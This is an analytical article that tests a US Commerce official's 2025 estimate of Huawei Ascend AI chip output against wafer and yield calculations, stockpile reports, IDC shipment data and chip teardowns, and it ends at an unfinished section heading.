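# Jeffrey Kessler's 2025 estimate of Huawei Ascend chip output, checked against other estimates and later data

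## Kessler's statement and how Ascend chips are counted

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells its Ascend AI chips in China as an alternative to Nvidia's. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce these chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000" (Reuters, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, 2025). The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, roughly four times Kessler's ceiling.

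Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls, and he presented the figure as an official assessment. A fourfold gap is large for ordinary forecasting error, particularly with almost half the year already gone. Part of the difficulty is that people count Ascend chips in different ways. The main 2025 models were the 910B, which contains one large piece of processor silicon, and the 910C, which contains two. The same factory output therefore gives different totals depending on whether an analyst counts pieces of silicon or finished chips. Huawei's production capacity, actual production and deliveries are also different quantities.

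### Export controls and why Congress wanted a number

The US has increasingly restricted Huawei's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2019. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. US rules also bar the best foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), Taiwan's TSMC, from making advanced chips for Huawei. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's most advanced chips, but the controls deny it the best chipmaking tools. Since December 2024 the US has also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

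The 12 June hearing was formally about BIS's budget. BIS wanted $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year, partly to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the US and to raise the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argued for the spending in his opening remarks, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025). He quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and accused Beijing of stealing chips and exploiting loopholes to move chip production to China.

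Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make. A ban on Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese companies short of computing power if Huawei can make very few, but mostly hands Nvidia's customers to Huawei if it can make a great many. Axios noted that some in the industry already believed the controls cut American firms off from a huge market and spur innovation inside China.

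In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited Kessler's estimate on the other side of that argument, in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The committee argued that restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese suppliers, because they could not match Nvidia's scale. In December the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick again, after press reports that estimates of Ascend production capacity had figured in the decision to allow sales of the much stronger H200. An error in Kessler's estimate, in either direction, could therefore have pushed policy the wrong way.

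### The exchange in June 2025

Lutnick, Kessler's boss, had already used the figure of 200,000, casually, at a Senate budget hearing on 4 June, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked how many advanced chips the US and China would each make that year. Lutnick answered for the US in wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, giving current output as 200,000 against demand of 10 million. He said a deal with TSMC would raise output to "1.2 million chips", then corrected himself to wafers. On China, he first said that they claimed to be making such chips "and they are not". Coons then offered a Financial Times figure of fewer than 400,000, and Lutnick replied, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000."

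Lutnick had used the same number for American wafers a minute earlier, which is a little unnerving. That may be a coincidence, and Kessler's more careful answer eight days later suggests that the department had an assessment behind the figure. But the figure first became public as an offhand correction to a newspaper report.

Coons was probably thinking of a Financial Times story from February. According to Tsai and Li's summary of it in the trade paper DigiTimes, Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, or 400,000 chips in total. The same story put 2024 output at 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs. By that count, a ceiling of 200,000 for 2025 implies no growth in the number of chips, in a year when Huawei was bringing a new model into volume production.

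Press coverage of Lutnick's remark made its scope vaguer. Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind* quotes Bloomberg's account, which described the 200,000 as advanced chips of the kind that train AI services "or run smartphones". Taken literally, this cannot be right, since Huawei had been selling phones with advanced Chinese-made processors since 2023 and phones sell by the million. Coons had introduced the subject as AI chips, and neither man mentioned phones in the exchange. On 5 June, TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) compared Lutnick's estimate with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025. The public estimates therefore already differed by a factor of four a week before Kessler's hearing.

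The official record of that hearing is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), Serial No. 119-24. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* gives the fullest press account of the questions. Huizenga asked Kessler whether Lutnick's 200,000 was the US government's formal projection (Zafar's text has "production", presumably a slip) and whether it meant Huawei's advanced AI chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler answered the second part clearly. "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000," he said, calling this "our assessment". He projected that most or all of the chips would go to companies within China.

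Kessler spoke only of Huawei, while Lutnick had been answering a question about the whole of China. The two statements are compatible. Tsai and Li put Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production above 75%, so a national total of 200,000 would mean more than 150,000 from Huawei, which is consistent with Kessler's "at or below 200,000". Both answers may also have come from one internal estimate that Lutnick described loosely.

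Kessler told the subcommittee not to take "too much comfort" from the number. He said China was investing huge amounts to make both more and better AI chips, and that it was critical for the US "not to have a false sense of security". This warning of a steep trend was a substantial part of his answer, so any fair scoring of the statement has to include it alongside the low ceiling he gave for one year. But because the warning contains no number, it cannot make up for the ceiling if the ceiling was wrong.

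Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China was closing the gap. For comparison, Zafar cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers alone in 2024. Kessler replied that the administration's policy was to get American chips into use around the world and to keep American technology out of the hands of companies like Huawei. In Zafar's account, he did not return to the number.

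Neither Reuters nor Zafar reports any method behind the estimate, or any range beyond the upper limit. Kessler apparently did not say which Ascend models he meant, or whether the figure included chips that Huawei assembled around silicon from TSMC, which it had obtained in quantity despite the controls. Including or excluding those chips could change the figure considerably. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told Lutnick in December that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea" (*Moolenaar*, 2025). Kessler told the hearing that adversaries were "very good at finding ways around the rules, and that's happening".

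Kessler's wording became less precise as others repeated it. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) said Huawei could make "just 200,000", dropping the "or below". Gao, in *Huawei hits a ceiling*, kept the upper limit but turned capacity into expected output. By July the House Select Committee on the CCP was using "about 200,000", which is no longer an upper limit. These versions are inaccurate, but they are more favorable to Kessler than his own words. An estimate of "about 200,000" allows for a somewhat higher result, which "at or below" rules out.

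### From wafer to finished chip

To make Ascend chips, a foundry prints the same circuit many times across a disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Some dies are too defective to use. The share that work well enough to sell is the yield, which can be very low for large dies made on a difficult manufacturing process. Packaging then combines the working logic dies, which do the calculating, with stacks of HBM in a single assembly, which is the finished chip that customers buy. A few more units fail at this stage, so packaging has its own yield.

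If nothing else runs short, the arithmetic is:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ logic dies per chip

Analysts who assume different yields will get very different chip counts from the same number of wafers. If a wafer had room for 80 dies, for example, a 20% yield would give 16 good dies, enough for eight 910Cs before packaging losses. A 40% yield would give enough for 16, and a 60% yield enough for 24. These percentages come from press reports about the 910C. In November 2024, Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relayed a Reuters figure of 20%. The Financial Times story of February 2025 reported a yield of nearly 40% and a Huawei target of 60%.

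It isn't always clear what such a percentage measures, either. Trivium China also gives a yield of 50% for the one-die 910B. If two dies each have a 50% chance of working, both will work 25% of the time. So the 20% figure for the two-die chip could describe dies of similar quality, if it refers to untested pairs. But manufacturers normally test dies before packaging them, so that one bad die doesn't waste a good one.

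Memory supply is a separate limit on output. A logic die is not a usable AI chip without HBM beside it, so a company with too little memory will have dies it cannot use. Total output depends on whichever part runs out first.

The two-die design of the 910C is the easiest place to go wrong, because "chips" and "dies" look interchangeable in a headline. The gap between the two counts depends on the mix of models:

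| Mix of models | Finished chips | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips, all 910B | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 200,000 chips, all 910C | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Huawei's reported 2025 plan (Tsai and Li): 300,000 910B and 100,000 910C | 400,000 | 500,000 |

IEEE ComSoc's later report, *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, also shows the gap between die and chip counts, on a larger scale. It relays a Bloomberg story that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies. If the other 400,000 went into one-die chips, the total would be one million finished chips. According to the same story, 600,000 was roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, more than Kessler's limit for all Ascend models.

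Kessler estimated Huawei's "capacity", which is hard to pin down because Huawei has no large foundry of its own. Its capacity depends on how many wafers SMIC sets aside for Ascend and how many go to phone processors and other customers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Ascend all its advanced production lines. Nobody expected SMIC to do that, but the calculation implies that Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 must rest on an assumption about wafer allocation, yield or memory, and he did not say which.

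Production is the number of chips made, and it cannot exceed capacity. If Huawei and its suppliers made more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the assessment was wrong, regardless of how headlines reported it. Shipments are a less strict test, because a chip that Huawei finished in December 2024 and delivered in January counts towards 2025 shipments but not 2025 production. Huawei could also package and sell dies that it had stored for a year or more, including those from TSMC.

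## Estimates from wafers, yields and memory supply

Outside analysts mostly estimated Huawei's 2025 output either from the number of wafers SMIC could spare for Ascend or from the dies and memory stacks Huawei had already stockpiled. The wafer calculations are flexible enough to support almost any total. The stockpiles are much harder to reconcile with Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips, because by most accounts they held enough for several times that number even without new production from SMIC.

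### How many wafers 200,000 chips need

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed public inputs in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* on 7 March 2025, three months before Kessler's hearing. A 910B die measures 665.61 mm². A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 106 such dies, but CSIS estimated that it holds roughly 80, because rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. A source told CSIS that about 20% of the 80, or 16, worked fully. An unknown further share worked at reduced performance, but Huawei's customers had little interest in those.

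That 20% contradicts the yield of nearly 40% that the Financial Times had reported two weeks earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper said the yield had doubled in a year and had made the Ascend production line profitable for the first time. Industry sources told CSIS that the report was wrong and the yield was still 20%. Allen suggests that the newspaper's two anonymous sources counted degraded dies as good ones, in which case the two figures measure different things. He also notes that when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects. If 40% of SMIC's dies were also free of defects, SMIC would have nearly matched TSMC's early results with worse equipment, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure. The banks Mizuho and Morgan Stanley later used 30%.

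At a 20% yield, each wafer gives eight 910Cs before packaging losses, so Huawei would need 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month, to make 200,000 910Cs. At a 30% yield, each wafer gives 24 good dies, enough for 12 910Cs, and Huawei would need about 16,700 wafers a year, or 1,400 a month. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, Huawei would need a third more wafers in either case.

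| Die yield | 910Cs surviving packaging | Wafers a year for 200,000 910Cs | Wafers a month | Share of 20,000 a month | Share of 45,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 25,000 | 2,083 | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 75% | 33,333 | 2,778 | 14% | 6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16,667 | 1,389 | 7% | 3% |
| 30% | 75% | 22,222 | 1,852 | 9% | 4% |

The last two columns use different estimates of SMIC's capacity. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 a month for 7 nm and more advanced nodes by the end of the year, and called that forecast conservative. CSIS's sources reported a target of 50,000 by the same date, after SMIC obtained American-made tools that other Chinese companies had bought and barely used. Morgan Stanley put capacity at 22,000 a month for 2025 and expected it to nearly double in 2026, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades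 SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*.

The lower capacity figures apply to chips finished in 2025. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites J.P. Morgan analysts' estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into dies, plus two more for packaging and assembly. If so, a wafer that SMIC started after April 2025 could not have become a finished 910C that year, so the expansion planned for December could not have added to 2025 output.

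So 200,000 910Cs would have taken between 7% and 14% of SMIC's 7 nm output, or less if some of the chips were one-die 910Bs. That is a reasonable allocation, because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on these lines, and SemiAnalysis explained that small phone chips make better business sense than huge AI dies while yields are poor. An official who assumed that Ascend got a tenth of the line, and who ignored every other source of dies, could have reached 200,000 with correct arithmetic. But assuming half the line would have given 960,000 before packaging losses, with the same 20,000 wafers and 20% yield.

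Nobody outside the two companies knows the real allocation, so analysts infer it. The yields they use are either guesses or come from unnamed sources. Their results for a single factory differ widely, so the method leaves a lot of uncertainty.

J.P. Morgan expected Chinese factories to make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025, enough for at most 325,000 910Cs. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascend, with 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield by the end of the year. If those figures applied to all twelve months, SMIC would make almost two million good dies, far more than J.P. Morgan expected.

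The bank's revenue forecast can be used to check this once the units are corrected. Zafar gives expected 2025 revenue as RMB58.5 million, which would be only 1,170 chips at the stated RMB50,000 per 910B. The figures must be in billions, because Zafar gives the 2027 forecast as RMB136 million and the bank's later note gives that same forecast as 136 billion yuan. RMB58.5 billion would buy 1.17 million 910Bs. This may be lower than two million because 7,000 wafers and a 30% yield were levels for late in the year. Either figure implies more than a million Chinese-made dies, although the forecast made headlines for its "abysmal yields". The forecast also has Huawei switching to the 910C only in 2026, which conflicts with every report of Huawei's product plans.

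SemiAnalysis gave a still higher estimate, expecting SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about four times J.P. Morgan's figure. SemiAnalysis was also imprecise with units in places. It wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every die works, so several million a year would be more consistent with that wafer output.

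### The dies from TSMC

Huawei may not have needed many SMIC wafers for 2025. TSMC had made a large number of 910B dies for companies secretly buying for Huawei, and had shipped them to China in violation of US export controls. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published on 16 April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) named the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and put its purchases at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. They estimated that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies this way. Government officials had given CSIS a lower figure, more than two million, and said that Huawei already had all of them.

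Two million dies are enough for one million 910Cs. If a quarter of those fail in packaging, as CSIS's industry sources reported, about 750,000 remain, the figure in Wccftech's headline, *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. These losses come from damage and defects in joining two dies and their memory into one package. They are separate from SMIC's 20% yield, which applies only to dies made in China.

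The 750,000 figure is a stock, not a forecast for 2025, and Huawei could use it up at any pace. It had probably used part of it already, because SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. For 2025, SemiAnalysis expected shipments of 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

Those 2025 shipments would contain about 1.46 million dies. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years together would require just under two million dies, or about 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. The true number is a little higher because some of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, which contain more dies. SemiAnalysis put the TSMC stockpile at 2.9 million dies, so by its figures Huawei could have built nearly everything it shipped in both years without SMIC.

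SemiAnalysis did not claim that this happened. Its totals include dies from both foundries, and in September it expected the TSMC stock to last up to nine more months. It said Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues went further in April, writing that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs and that every chip investigators had obtained contained TSMC dies. If CSIS's figure of two million is closer to the truth, SMIC would have had to supply roughly 600,000 dies over the two years, which is within even J.P. Morgan's cautious estimate.

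If the stockpile was real and Huawei had enough memory to go with it, an analyst could be badly wrong about SMIC's yield, or about how many wafers SMIC allocated to Ascend, and still get Huawei's 2025 shipments about right.

### Whether memory was the limit

SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it ran short of dies. By its count, China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly. Seven million stacks arrived between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls, and 31 December, when companies had to comply.

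Huawei also had four months' warning, because the government's plan to restrict HBM leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. Allen compared the result to "attacking without the surprise". His industry sources said Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a full year of its expected production.

Some HBM still reached China after the export controls began. The rules covered HBM sold by itself but allowed the sale of weaker chips with HBM attached. Patel and colleagues described a route in which CoAsia Electronics, a Samsung distributor, sent HBM to a design company called Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped to China. Buyers there could melt the solder and recover the HBM. Patel and colleagues suspected the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier. By September, SemiAnalysis believed this route had closed, though it did not rule out others.

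SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei had enough dies to easily make more than 805,000 chips in 2025, and would have made 1.175 million with unlimited memory. By those figures, the memory shortage would have reduced output by about 370,000 chips. The firm also pointed out that Chinese officials in trade talks had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but had not asked for better access to TSMC or to lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on wafers. These requests are decent evidence of what China expected to run out of next, though negotiators may also ask for whatever seems easiest to get.

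The published numbers don't quite imply a shortage in 2025, however. If a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, the chips that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 would hold about eight million stacks, leaving five million of the original 13 million. Packaging failures would account for some of the difference, since a failed package can also ruin its memory. A 25% failure rate would bring total use to about 10.5 million. Other Chinese chip companies may also have taken a share. In April Patel and colleagues described the whole 13 million as Huawei's stockpile, while the September article described it as China's.

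Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reached a similar view in 2026. It estimated that Huawei had made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 without using up its HBM, and that the leftover stock, together with memory smuggled in during 2025, could support roughly 430,000 more 910Cs. SemiAnalysis was therefore probably right that memory would become the constraint, but expected it to happen too soon.

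Even with this uncertainty, the limit is well above 200,000. That many 910Cs would need 1.6 million stacks, less than a quarter of what Samsung shipped in December 2024. SemiAnalysis called the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark", mainly because a small share of SMIC's wafers would soon be enough for more than a million dies. The stockpiles were a better argument because they don't depend on a forecast of SMIC's production.

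### Reports of what Huawei planned

Journalists also estimated Huawei's output several times in 2025 by asking people who had seen its plans. The Financial Times reported the lowest total, 400,000 chips, in February. Two months later the Wall Street Journal reported more than 800,000. The buyers included state-owned telecom carriers and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Set to Test New Ascend 910D AI Chip* (2025).

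Plans may well have changed between the two reports. In April the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, and some Chinese customers began talks with Huawei about larger 910C orders. The Financial Times was also reporting production, while the Wall Street Journal was reporting deliveries.

In May Mizuho, a Japanese bank, produced a figure between the two. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) presented it as a shipment forecast, but the original wording was vaguer. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, quotes the analyst Vijay Rakesh's estimate of "Ascend 910a/b/c potentially at 700k+ units in 2025E", an aside in a note about Nvidia. Rakesh put SMIC's yield at about 30%, but the quoted sentence gives no wafer count, so the total can't be derived from the yield. The estimate also includes the 910A, which went out of production in 2020. It is weak evidence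 and doesn't independently confirm the Wall Street Journal's number.

Bloomberg's report at the end of September, carried in full by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, is more useful because it gives figures for both chips and dies. Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for some state-linked projects. It would distribute up to one million dies across the whole Ascend line in 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of those, at two dies each. If the remaining 400,000 all went into 910Bs, Huawei would end the year with as many as 700,000 finished chips.

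Readers who saw only the 910C figure could easily have mistaken 300,000 for Huawei's entire output. Bloomberg's sources said the die projections included inventory and Huawei's own yield estimates, so the projections are weak evidence of how much SMIC made in 2025. The sources also said Huawei had struggled to ship 910Cs for much of the year and had improved output over the summer.

Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis published estimates within a month of each other. Their totals are fairly close, at up to 700,000 chips for Bloomberg and 805,000 for SemiAnalysis, but the two differ widely on how much computing power Huawei was selling. SemiAnalysis estimated that 653,000 of the chips were 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number. Because each 910C contains two dies, SemiAnalysis's estimate implies almost 50% more dies in total.

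The lower press figures persisted after higher estimates had been published. In a Council on Foreign Relations article on Huawei and Nvidia, Chris McGuire modeled a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which he described as "double the highest public estimates". The web page shows no publication date, but the article discusses a decision that the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025. By then the Wall Street Journal's figure was more than seven months old and SemiAnalysis's was three months old, and both were above 800,000. McGuire's claim is also wrong for 910Cs alone, the chips his scenario assumes, because SemiAnalysis's figure for them was 653,000, well over half of 800,000.

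McGuire cited SemiAnalysis for a 2025 total of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but the firm's September article gives 805,000. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026, and covered only the 910Cs that Huawei could build with Chinese-made memory. McGuire seems to have applied this forecast of a shortage to 2025. The error doesn't undermine his main argument, since he calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing output. But a reader in December 2025 would have thought that Kessler's number was near the bottom of a range that ended at 400,000, when two of the best-known estimates were twice that.

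## Shipment data and teardowns

Reuters published the first widely reported count of Huawei's 2025 deliveries, taken from an IDC report, on 1 April 2026. Khaleej Times ran the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million from all Chinese vendors. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million and AMD 160,000, for a total of about 4 million.

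### What IDC counted

IDC's definitions are only known publicly through press reports. Reuters refers to "AI accelerator cards" in the AI server market, which excludes phone processors, but switches to "AI chips" for Huawei without explaining whether a card and a chip are the same thing. If IDC counted a two-die 910C as two units, the number of finished chips would be lower. Even if every unit were half a 910C, Huawei would have shipped 406,000 finished chips.

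Other uncertainties could move the number either way. IDC may have included server cards that use Huawei's smaller Ascend chips, such as the 310, which are designed to run already-trained models. It may also have left out chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud business. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it had counted either, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account of IDC's next report.

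The one decent check on IDC's method comes from Cambricon, a smaller, publicly listed Chinese chip designer that publishes its unit sales. Epoch AI found 117,436 units in Cambricon's 2025 annual report, compared with IDC's figure of about 116,000. Around 7,000 of the reported units were probably small chips for devices outside data centers, which would make IDC's count about 5% too high. That is a good result, but IDC could have used Cambricon's own disclosures, and it had no equivalent disclosure from Huawei.

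IDC's next report, which covers the first half of 2026, also puts Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2025 at more than 300,000 accelerators, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Kessler gave his estimate on 12 June. Huawei would have shipped about 270,000 by then at an even pace, or about 240,000 if shipments had started at zero in January and climbed steadily. So on IDC's count, Huawei had probably passed Kessler's ceiling for the whole year before he announced it. Some of those chips may have been made in 2024, but that would not explain the roughly 500,000 that Huawei shipped in the second half of 2025.

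### A much lower total from DIGITIMES

Four weeks after the Reuters story, the research arm of the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes forecast in *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies shipments of about 900,000 in 2025, or 750,000 fewer than IDC's figure.

DIGITIMES's restriction to "high-end" chips could explain much of the gap. IDC's total includes about 265,000 cards from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and 116,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin, and DIGITIMES may have judged many of them too weak to include. But the restriction can't easily explain the whole gap. If all of IDC's 812,000 Huawei chips were high-end, DIGITIMES's total would leave only 88,000 for all other Chinese vendors combined, and Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon alone sold about 110,000 of its main AI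 chip, the Siyuan 590.

Excluding the older Ascend 910B would make the figures fit, but it would be an odd cutoff, because a threshold that removed the 910B should also remove Cambricon's Siyuan 590. On a performance measure that Epoch AI cites from the brokerage Bernstein, the 910B scores 5,120 and the Siyuan 590 scores 4,493. Unless IDC's Huawei figure includes many small Ascends, the two firms probably disagree about how many large Ascends Huawei shipped.

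DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of Chinese shipments in 2026. If its share was also about half in 2025, as IDC found, Huawei shipped roughly 450,000 of the 900,000 high-end chips. That is little more than half of IDC's number but still more than twice Kessler's. Shipments of 200,000 would put Huawei's share at 22%, which is hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES's description of the company as far ahead of its domestic competitors.

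### Three figures near 800,000

IDC's 812,000 is very close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis had forecast in September 2025 and to the 800,000 that Epoch AI later published. The Epoch AI figure provides almost no additional support for the other two.

Epoch AI estimates most companies' chip sales from revenue and prices, or from the company's own disclosures, but for Huawei it combines other analysts' estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which was still being updated in January 2026, describes the method. It compares SemiAnalysis's split of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs with Bernstein's 350,000 of each and Bloomberg's report of about 300,000 910Cs. Epoch trusted SemiAnalysis most, because it gave far more detail and knew the industry well, and settled on about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, so its total is in effect SemiAnalysis's forecast, rounded.

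They had reached it before Reuters reported the IDC data, so IDC was not one of their inputs. The two estimates near 800,000 are therefore possibly independent, one built from supplies of dies and memory and the other from shipments. They differ by less than 1%, but neither method is that precise. The Wall Street Journal had been reporting "more than 800,000" since April 2025, so both firms had a prominent number to compare their results with. Bernstein's 700,000 and the lower DIGITIMES total give a better idea of the uncertainty.

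You et al. also compared estimates for 2024. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 910Bs, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000. The Financial Times reported 200,000, about half as many. Its figure for planned output in 2025, 400,000 chips, was also about half of what IDC later counted. A 2025 estimate based on the newspaper's 2024 figure would have started too low.

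### What the teardowns found

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, announced on 25 August that it had finished its initial analysis of a 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. TechInsights also found HBM2E, an older type of HBM, from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in two different samples.

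This is direct physical evidence that Huawei put foreign parts in at least some of its best chips. TSMC's response supports the idea that they came from old stock. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports TSMC's statement that the die is the same one the firm analyzed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one, and that TSMC has since stopped making and selling those chips. TSMC had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits the reports of a large stockpile. The memory is also consistent with old stock, since Epoch AI describes the Samsung stacks that China stockpiled in 2024 as mostly HBM2E.

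A few samples are much weaker evidence about Huawei's output as a whole. If Huawei had built half of its 910Cs with SMIC dies, two chips chosen at random would still both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time. Two such results can't rule out an SMIC share as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The samples also weren't random. TechInsights analyzed whatever it could get by August, and Huawei probably used its TSMC stock early.

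A teardown also can't show how many chips Huawei made, because the samples would contain the same parts whether it had made 50,000 910Cs or 650,000. Notebookcheck missed this when it wrote that the teardown had confirmed reports of Huawei obtaining TSMC dies for "nearly three million Ascend chips". The teardown confirmed only where some dies came from. The 2.9 million figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of dies, which would be enough for about half that many 910Cs.

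### Smaller dies in 2026

No one has published a measured yield for SMIC's Ascend dies in 2026, so the best new evidence is the design of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950. It entered volume production in early 2026 and has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² each in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield, because it expected to depend much more on SMIC once its stock of TSMC-made dies ran down.

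Larger dies fail more often because each one covers more of the wafer and is more likely to include a defect. If defects fall at random, the relationship is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that the yield on 665 mm² dies was 20%, which implies about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, 38% of 400 mm² dies would work. A wafer also fits about 140 of these smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger ones, after allowing for waste at the edge. The table shows the resulting number of chips per wafer, before packaging losses.

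| Yield at 665 mm² | Implied yield at 400 mm² | 910Cs per wafer | Ascend 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 8 | 27 |
| 30% | 48% | 12 | 34 |
| 40% | 58% | 16 | 40 |

Huawei would get 2.5 to 3.5 times as many chips from each wafer even if SMIC's manufacturing did not improve. The gain is largest when yields are lowest, so the redesign makes most sense if Huawei expected SMIC's yields to stay low. The real gain may be smaller because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, which could have more defects, and because the chip also seems to need separate dies for input and output.

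The Council on Foreign Relations had drawn a gloomier conclusion from Huawei's published plans, noting that the 2026 chip would be less powerful than the 910C. It suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make high-performing chips at scale. That is compatible with Epoch AI's explanation, since a company with poor yields can reasonably choose to make many more chips that are each somewhat worse. In April 2026, DIGITIMES still listed low yields among the main limits on Chinese vendors, along with unstable memory supplies.

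### How the 2026 forecasts are doing

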